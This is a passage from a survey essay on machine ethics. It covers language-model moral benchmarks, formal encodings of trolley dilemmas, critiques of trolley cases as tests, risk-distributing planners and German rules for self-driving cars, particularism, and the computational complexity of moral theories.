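| Before deciding | +0.052 | 52.6% | 0.79 |
| After deciding | +0.230 | 61.5% | 0.64 |

Samway and colleagues say that reasoning before a decision tends to favour deontological principles, but on average it is almost evenly balanced and leans slightly towards consequentialism. Deontological reasons outnumber consequentialist ones only in dilemmas about gender and social status. The difference between the two rows is better supported. Models asked to justify a choice they have already made write more about consequences, even though those choices save fewer people.

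The categories help explain this odd combination. Treating all lives as equal counts as deontological, but it is also a reason to save five people over one. Models that gave this reason more often also saved the larger group more often. Rewarding someone's past contribution counts as consequentialist, although no choice can change the past. None of the 16 reasons concerns using a person as a means or the difference between killing and letting die, so the classification can't identify a model that reasons by double effect.

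*MoReBench* (2025) uses a language model to check the reasoning in each response against a set of criteria, without sorting the reasons by theory. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, such as deciding whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something seriously harmful to a response, to +3, for something essential.

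The benchmark is designed to reward good reasoning whatever the conclusion. To test this, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the printed scoring formula is easy to misapply because it multiplies each weight by its own sign, which turns −3 into 3. If a programmer enters 1 whenever a response does what a criterion describes, as the accompanying text suggests, harmful advice will raise the score. The formula works only if 1 means that the response met a positive criterion or avoided a negative one.

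The 14 models tested in *MoReBench*, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, satisfied on average 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same company, apparently because they write out more of their steps. Adjusting the scores for length removed most of this advantage. For commercial models, the reasoning graded is usually a summary produced for the user, so a low score may reflect omissions in the model's reasoning or only in the summary.

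In a separate set of 150 scenarios, the models had to argue from a theory they were given. They scored 65.9% on Kant's ethics and 64.8% on utilitarianism, but 58.0% on Aristotle's virtue ethics. These scores measure how well a model can argue from a theory on request, not which theory, if any, determines its verdicts when nobody names one.

### Having the model write the logic

A hybrid system uses a language model only to translate the story into formulas, and a solver does the reasoning. *Consistency Is Not Validity* extracts dilemmas from classical works and covers the first part of this process. The language model Gemma-4 31B writes each dilemma's premise and two duties as statements about true-or-false variables, and the solver Z3 checks that the duties conflict.

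For Sartre's student, the variables could be `join` and `stay`. Each is a duty, and the premise states that he can't do both. The candidate passes because the premise makes the duties incompatible. If the model left out the premise, Z3 would reject the candidate because the student could do both.

But the prompt includes an instruction to make the duties mutually exclusive where possible, for example by writing one as X and the other as "not X". The duties would then be `join` and `not join`, which conflict in any situation, so the premise isn't needed to produce the conflict. Suppose a man has promised to visit his mother and to finish a report, and has a whole free weekend. If the model writes the duties as `visit` and `report`, Z3 will reject the case. If it writes them as `visit` and `not visit`, on the assumption that the report rules out the visit, Z3 will accept a dilemma that doesn't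 exist. Z3's result then depends on whether the model's translation already contains the conflict.

Z3 rejected 16% of the candidates. The translation's error rate could be higher or lower, because some rejected passages may have contained no real conflict and some accepted formulas may be wrong. Measuring it requires people to compare formulas with passages.

The studies above give a rough idea of how reliably language models turn moral text into formal labels. In Huang's study, two families of models agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both had classified, although agreement doesn't prove that either was right. The model that Samway and colleagues used to sort reasons matched human labels with an F1 score of 0.82 out of 1, a measure that penalises both missed and false labels. The model that checks *MoReBench*'s criteria scored 0.76 on a similar measure. Models thus seem better at identifying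 what somebody decided than why, and applying a moral principle such as double effect requires information about why.

This system also doesn't use Z3 to judge any act. To apply double effect to Footbridge, the translation would need causal equations as well. In the story, the man's body will stop the trolley, and the language model would have to encode either his death or the impact as the cause of the five being saved. HERA's test forbids the push if the cause is his death and permits it if the cause is the impact. Berreby and colleagues complained that ACORDA's programmer had supplied the answer in a label. The language model would likewise supply the answer, in an equation, possibly without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

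A hybrid still has an advantage over a language model that answers directly, because anyone can read the formulas and dispute them. A researcher can also test the translator by having it translate the same story several times, with small changes such as an added remark about the weather. If the solver's verdict changes, at least one translation is wrong. Even if the verdict stays the same, the translator may be making the same mistake every time, which a researcher can find only by comparing the formulas with the story.

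## Whether trolley cases are a fair test of a machine

Researchers often check a moral program by giving it dilemmas and comparing its verdicts with people's. Pereira and Saptawijaya did this with ACORDA, and Jin and colleagues scored language models by how far their choices differed from those of visitors to the Moral Machine website. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that such agreement can't show that a machine acts ethically, because philosophers never designed these dilemmas to supply correct answers.

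### LaCroix's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. A benchmark is a dataset together with a way of measuring performance on it. To score a program that classifies images, for example, researchers need images whose correct labels they already know.
2. Philosophers use thought experiments for something else. They vary a story until people's intuitions change, then look for the feature that explains the change.
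3. Their conclusion is conditional: *if* your intuitions about the cases are such and such, *then* this principle explains them.
4. A dilemma therefore supplies no correct answer against which to score a machine.
5. Researchers fill the gap with survey results, which record what people think and not what is right.

A machine that scores high on trolley-style tests agrees with some group of people on average, but may still choose wrongly. LaCroix worries that if these tests became the accepted standard, a company could call its car ethical because it did well on them.

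The argument's weakest point is the claim that dilemmas are designed to have no right answer. Thomson's argument works only if it is clearly wrong for the surgeon to cut up a healthy patient. If that case had no right answer, she couldn't use it to test a principle. LaCroix compares dilemmas to the philosopher Edmund Gettier's cases, in which someone has a justified true belief that doesn't seem to be knowledge. LaCroix takes the success of Gettier's cases to show only that many philosophers share an intuition. But a philosopher can also treat that intuition as evidence about knowledge, and the intuition about the surgeon as evidence about morality.

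LaCroix needs only the weaker claim that the story doesn't determine the correct answer. Somebody has to supply one from a theory or an intuition, and the score is only as good as that source. LaCroix concedes in a footnote that if philosophers had established that utilitarianism was correct, researchers could use dilemmas to validate a machine. The obstacle is therefore the lack of an agreed theory, which would also affect a test made of everyday cases wherever people disagree about them.

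Someone who thinks there are no moral facts could reply that public opinion is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts this but calls it beside the point, because researchers tend to present a measure of opinion as a measure of ethics. Researchers can fix this fairly easily by reporting the result as agreement with a named population.

### Testing a machine without an answer key

The best reply to LaCroix is that a dilemma can expose a fault even if nobody knows the right verdict. Huang's language models reversed their verdicts when the same question was reworded so that the same verdict required a "no" instead of a "yes", so at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. We can also tell without a survey that GenEth's rule for cars is mistaken, because it ranks each of the two acts above the other if the driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a pedestrian.

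Dilemmas can also reveal a principle that nobody meant to adopt. Under one encoding of Footbridge, HERA forbids pushing one man but permits pushing two who are roped together, a rule its designers did not set out to write. Comparing the two cases shows that a feature of the program's causal test explains its verdicts, which is how LaCroix says thought experiments should work. LaCroix allows that dilemmas have some proper uses in machine ethics, so this reply narrows the argument more than it refutes it.

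Consistency is a weak test, however, because a program that always refrains from acting will pass every rewording. The tester also has to decide which differences between cases shouldn't matter. Nearly everyone agrees that the order of the options is irrelevant, but the trolley cases were supposed to help us find out whether it matters that the agent pushes a man instead of dropping him through a trapdoor.

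### Whether hypothetical answers predict behaviour

Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what people do. Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested this by showing students an electroshock machine in a laboratory, wired to one cage with five mice and another with a single mouse. The experimenter told each student that the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. In all, 192 students faced this choice, and another 83 read a description of it and said what they would do.

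Only 16% of the students in the laboratory left the five mice to be shocked, compared with 34% of those who read the description. Bostyn et al. cite earlier virtual reality studies in which people were also more willing to sacrifice one for several than they were on paper.

All the students had also rated ten trolley-style dilemmas. Those who rated sacrifice as more appropriate were more likely to say they would press the button in the hypothetical version (an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 means no relation). For the real button, the odds ratio was 1.35 and not statistically significant. However, students who approved of sacrifice reported less doubt and discomfort about the real choice.

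The study gives stronger evidence that hypothetical answers and real behaviour differ on average than that the answers don't predict behaviour, though it is often taken to show the latter. The published test statistics imply that the real-life odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the hypothetical figure of 2.14. The students who faced the real cages had rated the dilemmas one to two weeks earlier, while the others apparently did everything in one sitting, which would make their answers look more consistent. A further analysis by Bostyn et al. favoured no relation by 5.6 to 1, though that ratio depends partly on the effect size the analyst considers likely beforehand.

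The students also doubted the set-up, on average putting the chance that no shock would follow at 55%. Only 12 were certain there would be none, most reported feeling very uncomfortable, and leaving out the sceptics didn't change the results. Still, pressing a button that may do nothing differs slightly from the choice the experimenters wanted to study.

Critics responded in the same journal. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out that earlier experiments, including their own, had already compared real and hypothetical trolley problems, and that this experiment had changed the victims to mice and the harm to electric shock. Bialek (2019) rejected the conclusion that we learn little from hypothetical dilemmas. Bostyn (2019) replied that the case for a difference between real and hypothetical dilemmas rested on three findings, including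 the higher rate of intervention with real mice.

People may not act the way they say they would in trolley cases, and how much this matters depends on what a program is for. A model of moral behaviour shouldn't be fitted to hypothetical answers alone. But a visitor to the Moral Machine is choosing a rule for a car, and what that person would do in a panic at the wheel isn't obviously relevant to which rule is best.

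### Self-driving cars

Several writers have argued that trolley cases only superficially resemble the crashes self-driving cars may face, which are the usual reason for thinking that a machine will one day face a trolley problem. The transport researcher Noah Goodall objects that trolley cases offer only two options, assume that the agent is certain of the situation and the outcome, and are very rare. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids add that the decisions differ in kind, because one person decides on the spot in a trolley case, while many people decide in advance how a car will behave. They also note that trolley cases leave out moral and legal responsibility, which a real crash always raises.

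LaCroix describes a fatal accident in which the software lacked the certainty that trolley cases assume. In 2018, a self-driving vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle in the street. The system had alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object, and its software made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians, so a better ranking of whose life to save would not have helped her.

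Johannes Himmelreich argues that the hard questions come from mundane situations, such as how a car should approach a crosswalk, and that extreme ones are a distraction. Ordinary manoeuvres matter because every car repeats them. If passing a cyclist at a certain distance carried a one in ten million chance of killing them, a billion such passes would kill about a hundred cyclists. Slower cars with wider margins would kill fewer but make journeys longer. Himmelreich thinks a city or society has to agree on such trade-offs politically, and that a moral theory alone is not enough to settle them.

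The usual story about a car is also in tension with itself, because the car has lost too much control to avoid a collision but has enough left to choose its victim. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* goes further and argues from vehicle dynamics that the best response is always an emergency stop, so the dilemma never arises. A tyre has limited grip, and steering uses some of the grip that braking needs. A car that brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in about 12 metres. If steering leaves only 80% of the grip for braking, the car needs about 15 metres, and it is still moving at around 22 km/h at the point where the car that braked in a straight line would have stopped.

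This is a good argument for braking first, but it doesn't remove the choice. If a pedestrian steps out eight metres ahead, a car that brakes in a straight line will hit them at about 29 km/h. A car that also steers might miss them and endanger somebody on the pavement. "Always brake in a straight line" may well be the right policy, but it places the risk on whoever is in front.

Defenders of the trolley comparison make a similar point about rarity. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. Even if a trolley case came up only once in 12 billion miles, about 1,000 would occur each year. That frequency is invented for illustration, but the argument doesn't depend on an exact figure. The software will do something in such a case, and its developers determine what it does even if they never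 considered the question.

It is still disputed whether the trolley problem is a helpful comparison for autonomous vehicles, a question Nyholm (2023) revisited in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that any car will ever have to solve a trolley problem, and finds nothing in the cases new to ethical theory or programming. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that accident programming has dominated a debate that should also cover responsibility for crashes and the workers the vehicles displace.

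The critics seem right that a car needs a general way of handling risk far more often than it needs a rule for choosing victims. Trolley cases still have some use, because any general way of handling risk also implies what to do in them.

### Distributing risk instead of choosing victims

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that works this way. At each time step, it generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path creates for every road user:

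R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm, from 0 for none to 1 for the greatest possible. The harm depends on whether the person is protected by a vehicle, where the impact falls, and how much the collision changes their speed. For road users A and B with masses m:

Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × relative speed

If a 1,500 kg car hits a 90 kg cyclist and bicycle at a relative speed of 10 m/s, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 m/s and the car's by about 0.6 m/s, so the collision is far more dangerous for the cyclist. The model does not include age, gender or quality of life.

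The planner then prefers paths that stay below a maximum acceptable risk. Among these, it chooses the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and travel time. If no path is acceptable, it ignores comfort and time and minimises the cost of risk alone:

J = w(B) × J(B) + w(E) × J(E) + w(M) × J(M) − w(B) × J(R)

- **J(B), the Bayes principle:** the average risk to all road users.
- **J(E), the equality principle:** the average difference in risk between any two of them.
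- **J(M), the maximin principle:** the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1.
- **J(R), the responsibility principle:** a discount for risk to people who are responsible for creating it, for example by breaking traffic rules.

Suppose a car with one passenger is passing a cyclist on a road with a barrier on the other side. It has three possible paths, and the worst possible harm is the same on each. The risks are in thousandths:

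| Path | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Average | Difference | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 9 | 14.5 |
| In between | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Close to the barrier | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A selfish planner, which considers only its passenger, passes close to the cyclist. The ethical planner drives close to the barrier if the Bayes principle has more than six times the weight of the equality principle. With equal weights, it takes a path between these two. So the programmer still has to decide how to weigh less risk overall against a fairer distribution of it. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a social consensus.

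The printed formulas contain two problems. First, the last term of the cost function repeats J(B) where the text calls for J(R), which would cancel the Bayes principle. Second, J(B) divides the total risk by the number of road users, but J(R) does not. With two road users, each person's risk counts at half weight in J(B). If one of them has a responsibility of 0.6, the formula subtracts 0.6 of that person's risk, leaving a net weight of −0.1. These two terms would then reward the car for putting that person in more danger, which Geisslinger and colleagues explicitly want to rule out. Dividing J(R) by the number of road users as well would fix this.

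Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one and with a standard one that doesn't consider risk, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Most risks were close to zero, so they examined the 100 highest for each group. The ethical planner greatly reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists compared with the selfish one, with a smaller increase in risk to the car's own occupants. This is partly because the planner minimises the same risk estimates that the comparison uses. The simulated accidents, a more independent check, broadly confirmed the pattern, but the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The simulated road users never reacted to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

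They cite a European Commission expert group that regards dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management. If we apply the formula to Switch, every probability and every harm is 0 or 1, and nobody is responsible for the danger. The Bayes term, which is the average risk to the six people, is 5/6 if the trolley goes straight and 1/6 if it turns. For both options, the equality term is 1/3 because one person's fate differs from that of the other five, and the maximin term is 1 because somebody dies. Only the Bayes term differs, so the planner turns the trolley. The numbers are the same in Footbridge, so it would also push the man. Although the planner was built to avoid trolley problems, it gives the same answers to them as a program that counts deaths.

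Later work has kept the basic approach. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) trains a simulated car using costs that include the Bayes, equality and maximin principles, and compares this with a selfish mode. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) objects that most planners still calculate risk only from the car's perspective or assume it is the same for everyone. The difference between the cyclist's 9.4 m/s and the car's 0.6 m/s shows why equal risk is a poor assumption.

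### The German rules

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose 14 members came from fields including philosophy, law, theology and the car industry, published 20 rules. Manufacturers should first design cars so that dilemmas don't arise, for example through defensive driving and better brakes. If harm is unavoidable, protecting human life takes priority over protecting animals and property. The commission noticed that this priority could go wrong if hitting a tanker caused an oil spill, but adopted the rule anyway because it is feasible and works in most cases.

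The commission did not think programmers could settle a choice between one human life and another beyond ethical question. In Germany, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may later find the driver not culpable. The commission argued that such judgements depend on the circumstances and are hard to turn into general instructions in advance.

Rule 9 covers unavoidable accidents:

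- The car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

In TUM's interview *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, was asked the standard question about hitting a child or an older person. The headline summarises his view that programmers should not decide who lives and who dies.

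The ban on offsetting victims seems to conflict with permission to reduce injuries. The commission reconciles them by considering the moment when the programmer writes the software and nobody knows who the victims will be. Suppose everyone is equally likely to be any of the six people in Switch. A policy of always turning gives each person a 1/6 chance of dying in such an accident, compared with 5/6 for always going straight. Turning is then in everyone's interest, including that of the person it eventually kills. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

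However, the argument works only if the policy reduces everyone's risk equally, as the commission requires. A car allowed to mount the pavement to save five passengers lowers the risk to people who ride in cars and raises it for people who only walk. The commission also refused to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several in an actual emergency. It cited a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that sacrificing innocent people to save others treats them as mere instruments.

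Under these rules, a car could not swerve into someone who was in no danger, so the act in Switch would be forbidden. The commission could not agree about cases where several people are already in danger and the car can save only some of them. Saving as many as possible seemed reasonable in such cases, but the commission recommended further study. A program that followed the commission would therefore have to record who was already in danger and who had helped create the risk. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues has no constraint for either, although its responsibility term gives less weight to the risk to people who break traffic rules.

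The German government adopted an action plan based on the report, according to Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport. Kriebitz et al. (2022) place the German code among several attempts to set collective standards so that the public will trust the technology. In 2021, parliament added rules for driverless vehicles to the Road Traffic Act. Section 1e requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives the highest priority to protecting human life. If the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The section does not mention the number of people in danger, so it leaves open the question the commission could not agree on.

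## Whether moral judgement can be written as rules

Germany's ethics commission doubted that programmers could settle choices between lives in advance, and some philosophers have the same doubt about moral judgement in general. How much this matters for a program such as HERA depends on what people expect from it, and three claims about such programs are easy to confuse:

1. Formalising a theory clarifies it. For example, writing double effect as a causal test reveals that the doctrine needs an account of where an impact ends and a death begins.
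2. A program can apply a theory. Given a causal model of Switch, HERA computes what double effect implies.
3. A program can settle a dilemma by finding out which act is right when people and theories disagree.

A program can apply moral theories without establishing which of them is right. HERA, for example, can apply both utilitarianism and double effect to Footbridge correctly and return opposite verdicts. Formalising a theory can also clarify it, even if no program could apply it. Researchers don't always distinguish between applying a theory, clarifying it and showing that it is right. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) reports that many of them count a program as a successful implementation of ethics if it resolves a dilemma in a particular way. At most, such a result shows that the program applies the theory its programmer had in mind.

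### Morality without principles

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, attacked the idea that a good person works out what to do by deduction from principles. A lecture handout, *Virtue and reason III* (2019), summarises his argument from hard cases:

1. If moral knowledge consists of principles, anyone who knows them and the facts can in principle deduce the answer to any case.
2. In some conflicts, people run out of reasons and can only tell each other, "You just don't see it."
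3. If the answer were deducible, these cases would not really be hard, and the people arguing would just not be clever enough.
4. Some of these cases really are hard, so moral knowledge does not consist of principles.

The third step is doubtful. The rules of chess determine which moves win from any position, but finding those moves can be extremely hard. A moral case might be hard for the same reason, or because nobody has yet found the right principle.

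McDowell also relied on Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that a rule doesn't determine its own application. Someone told to keep adding two might write 1,000, 1,004, 1,008 and insist that he is going on as before. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) extends the point to machines, and argues that more precise rules won't help because they need interpreting too. In the trolley programs, for example, a ban on using people as a means needs a test for what counts as a means, and the but-for test then needs a rule for when an impact and a death are separate events. However, a computer doesn't interpret its program. HERA always returns the same verdict for the same model, so the programmer decides where interpretation stops, and may stop it in the wrong place.

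Jonathan Dancy argues from holism about reasons, the view that a fact can count in favour of an act in one case but count for nothing, or even against it, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour is usually a reason to make it but sometimes a reason to keep quiet. In one of Dancy's examples, a boy squashes worms for fun. Pleasure usually counts in favour of doing something, but the boy's pleasure makes what he does worse.

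A program that adds up weighted features can't represent this. Let p be 1 if an act gives the agent pleasure and c be 1 if it is cruel, and compare two scores:

- Additive: a × p − b × c
- Holistic: p × (1 − 2c) − c

If a is positive, the additive score ranks enjoyed cruelty above joyless cruelty, whatever the value of b. The holistic score gives 1 for harmless fun, −1 for joyless cruelty and −2 for enjoyed cruelty. The models that Kim et al. and Noothigattu et al. fitted to the Moral Machine data are additive, so they assume that a feature counts the same way in every case, which Dancy denies.

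But the holistic score is still a rule that a program can follow, so holism doesn't show that morality can't be codified unless the exceptions never end. They might never end. A joke is out of place at a funeral unless the dead man asked for jokes, but even then it is out of place if his mother can't bear them. Default logic, which Horty used for Sartre's student, can represent such a series because a stronger default can defeat a weaker one, and an even stronger one can defeat that. The programmer doesn't have to finish the list before running the program, but the program will apply the old rule, without warning, to any case that needs an exception not yet on the list.

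Philosophers have proposed several positions between a complete moral code and no principles at all. W. D. Ross listed general duties but thought no exceptionless principle determines what to do when they conflict. Berker explains in *Particular Reasons* that people who accept several basic principles hope to leave room for judgement. In *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Cullity and Holton discuss weaker forms of particularism, the view that morality doesn't depend on principles. Cullity defends the view that some facts always count the same way and others don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Holton holds that a principle explains every moral truth but no finite set of principles explains them all. GenEth illustrates this on a small scale, since Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine its rule.

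A principle can also be useful to a person without being precise enough for a program. According to the encyclopedia, applying a guide to action may take judgement and sensitivity, so someone who believes in principles may still doubt that a program could apply them. For example, a person can use Rautenbach and Keet's label `mereMeans`, but a program can't apply it until somebody writes a test for it.

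The best answer to particularism may be to train a classifier on verdicts instead of writing rules. Most philosophers agree that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral fact. If they are right and there are moral truths, some function maps the complete non-moral facts of every case to the correct verdict. Both sides generally deny that this function is a principle, because it may be an enormous list that includes irrelevant details and explains nothing. But a classifier doesn't need to explain its verdicts, so a particularist could accept that a machine might judge well without containing any moral principles.

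This reply gives up the benefit of clarity and makes reliability harder to check. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* contrasts Gerry, who is predictable because he accepts certain principles, with Patty, who is predictable because she reliably assesses the reasons in each case. We can inspect Gerry's principles in advance, but we can trust Patty only on her record. Language models do not yet have such a record, as the reversals in Huang's tests show.

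### Choosing the facts

Even if principles can capture morality, somebody has to describe a case before a program can apply them to it. The objection is that the verdict depends on which facts the description includes, and that the person writing it, not the program, must use moral judgement to choose them. If so, that person does the hardest moral work before the program runs.

Suppose an emergency service uses a program to decide whom to treat first, an adult with an 80% chance of recovery or a child with a 60% chance. If the program considers only the chance of recovery, it picks the adult. One question Nallur lists for designers of such systems is whether children should come first regardless of their condition. A programmer who leaves out age has answered no, perhaps without noticing, and the program's output would not show that a choice had been made.

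Programs with hand-written causal models provide the clearest evidence for the objection. Nallur points out that a human has to build HERA's models in advance, and that the agent can't revise them when it learns something new or enters a new environment. In earlier examples, changing one equation made HERA permit the push in Footbridge. Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) describes a trolley model with eight variables, including whether it is raining, whether it is a public holiday and whether the train operators are stressed. The model could help predict a runaway trolley. But it has no variable for how the people came to be on the tracks, so it can't take account of Thomson's suspicion that the five are gangsters who tied the other man down.

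Learning from examples doesn't remove the problem. Stenseke quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who observed in 1962 that the builders of a learning machine interpret the world for it by deciding beforehand which things count as similar. Noothigattu and colleagues made such a decision when they left out whether the car swerved.

Language models can read a story in ordinary prose, which weakens the premise that a person must choose the facts to encode. However, a model still has to treat some details as important and others as irrelevant, and those choices are harder for a critic to inspect than a hand-written encoding.

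A defender can also reply that people make much of the selection once and then reuse it. Courts decide which kinds of evidence matter before they hear a particular case, and people still don't regard the hearing as a formality. The program can still derive something the programmer did not enter, as Berreby and colleagues' program did for Footbridge. A strange result, such as HERA's verdict on the two roped men, can also reveal that the selection was faulty.

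For the standard trolley cases, the objection still seems right, because there are only two acts and a handful of variables, and anyone can work out the verdict by hand once the equations are written. The objection is weaker when a robot has to compare thousands of possible plans, since no programmer could check them all, even after choosing the relevant facts perfectly. In both situations, having to choose the facts helps someone who wants to clarify a theory, because they must state their assumptions, but it is a serious problem for someone who claims that the program has settled the dilemma.

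### Right verdicts without moral reasons

Suppose a program had the right facts and always returned the right verdict. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that something would still be missing. They discuss autonomous weapons, but their reasoning applies to any machine that makes life-or-death decisions:

1. When somebody decides whether to kill, it matters morally that they act for the right reasons, and not just that they do the right thing.
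2. Acting for a reason involves treating some consideration as a reason, which requires something like a belief about it or finding it important.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. There is therefore a moral reason against letting machines make these decisions, even if they never make a mistake.

They support the first premise with human examples. A racist soldier might kill only people he is permitted to kill, but do it out of hatred, while a sociopathic soldier might follow every rule without caring about anyone. Most of us would object to sending either to war, even if their conduct was perfect.

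The argument about reasons differs from the complaint that machines will make mistakes because they lack human capacities. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, describe the common worry that robots lack empathy and other capacities that people need for moral decisions. Showing that a program performs well could answer that worry, but the argument about reasons would still apply however well the program performed.

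The simplest reply is that we only ask a machine to act correctly. We want a railway switch to send the trolley the right way, and it would be odd to complain that the switch doesn't care. The soldiers are disturbing partly because a hateful or indifferent person is likely to behave badly once nobody is watching. A machine might not carry that risk if engineers have verified its behaviour, although verifying it for every situation would be very difficult.

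Purves and colleagues accept that fewer mistakes could outweigh their objection. They also accept that the objection applies to an autonomous landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians, because it selects whom to kill without the right reasons, but not to an ordinary landmine, which selects no one. They allow that the autonomous mine might still be better overall. Even so, this distinction makes the objection look weak. If the autonomous mine spares a child whom the ordinary mine would have killed, it is hard to see who is worse off because the mine lacked the right reasons.

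The objection is stronger against programs that implement double effect, because the doctrine refers to intention. If a machine can't intend anything, it automatically meets the doctrine's condition that harm not be intended. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord could reply that their program has intentions, in the sense of stored goals that guide its actions. Tests on trolley cases couldn't resolve whether a stored goal is enough for a real intention, because that is a dispute about minds.

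Another way to avoid the problem is to let the program advise and leave the decision to a person. Nallur describes an early medical program for cases such as a patient refusing an antibiotic that could save his life. It could recommend, with reasons, that the nurse try again to change his mind, and she was free to ignore the recommendation. She would be using her own judgement if she considered the reasons and agreed, but the program would in effect be deciding if she followed its advice because she was busy and it was usually right. The designers never tested the program with real users, so it provides no evidence of which would happen.

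Advice and good conduct may be enough for a machine with a narrow task. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that they won't be enough for general-purpose AI, because a system that is both good and able to help with a wide range of tasks has to make its own moral judgements. This is plausible if "making a judgement" means working out what is right in a situation the designers never considered. It doesn't follow that the system must also have the attitudes Purves and colleagues require.

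### How long an exact answer takes

Even a clear, fully encoded moral theory may require too much calculation for a program to apply. Computational complexity measures how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Computer scientists usually call a problem of size n tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. If each additional item doubles the work, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more item in the same time.

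Stenseke applies this to the three main families of moral theory. For consequentialism, comparing single acts is easy because the program only has to evaluate each one once. Finding the best combination of acts is harder. Suppose a rescue robot at a tunnel crash can do up to n different things, each at most once, and has to find the best plan. The value of a combination may differ from the sum of its parts, since cutting a car open is useful only if someone then treats the driver. The order of the acts can matter too.

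| Possible actions | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 6.6 billion billion |

A computer that checked a billion plans a second would take about 210 years to check the last number of plans in the table. That estimate leaves out the work of predicting what each plan would lead to, and predicting outcomes from a large network of uncertain causes is intractable in general.

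The difficulty is related to Dancy's holism. Finding the best plan is hard because the value of an action depends on what else happens. If each action had a fixed value, the robot could include every action with a positive value, and checking 20 actions would take 20 steps.

A program that stores one instruction for every situation can respond almost at once, which makes deontology look much easier. But just 30 yes-or-no facts can describe more than a billion situations, and someone has to supply the right instruction for each. Shorter, more general rules save memory, but the program then has to work out whether a rule applies. If the programmer writes the rules in a sufficiently expressive logic, no algorithm can answer every question about what they imply.

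Virtue ethics concerns character more than single decisions, so Stenseke analyses only one part of it, learning from experience. To learn a rule from examples, a program chooses from a set H of possible rules. If one of them fits the correct verdicts perfectly, a sufficient number of examples is:

n = (1/ε) × ln(|H| / δ)

Here |H| is the number of possible rules, ε is the highest acceptable rate of error, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of exceeding it. For cases described by ten yes-or-no facts, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 140 examples are enough if each rule is a simple list of which facts must be true, must be false or don't matter. If the program considers every possible way of sorting the cases into permissible and impermissible, the formula gives about 7,100 examples. That is nearly seven times the number of different cases, so the program would in effect be memorising verdicts.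 Somebody must therefore restrict the possible rules beforehand for the program to learn from few examples, and a particularist would say that any useful restriction excludes the correct way of sorting the cases.

These results lead Stenseke to conclude that perfect moral machines are impossible. The usual remedy is approximation. Some methods guarantee a result within a certain distance of the best one, and can find it much faster. For many practical purposes this is enough, but it leaves three difficulties:

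- Someone has to decide how far from the best result is acceptable. If the best plan would save 100 people and the guaranteed one saves 50, mathematics can't determine whether 50 is enough.
- For some problems, even finding a good approximation is intractable. One of these resembles sharing a few babysitters among many children when nobody knows what the unattended ones are doing.
- A plan with nearly the best score may still do something forbidden. Suppose a program scores plans by lives saved and subtracts 50 for pushing somebody in front of a trolley. The best plan saves 1,000 people without a push. A method that guarantees 90% of the best score could return a plan that saves 950 people and includes a push that nobody needed.

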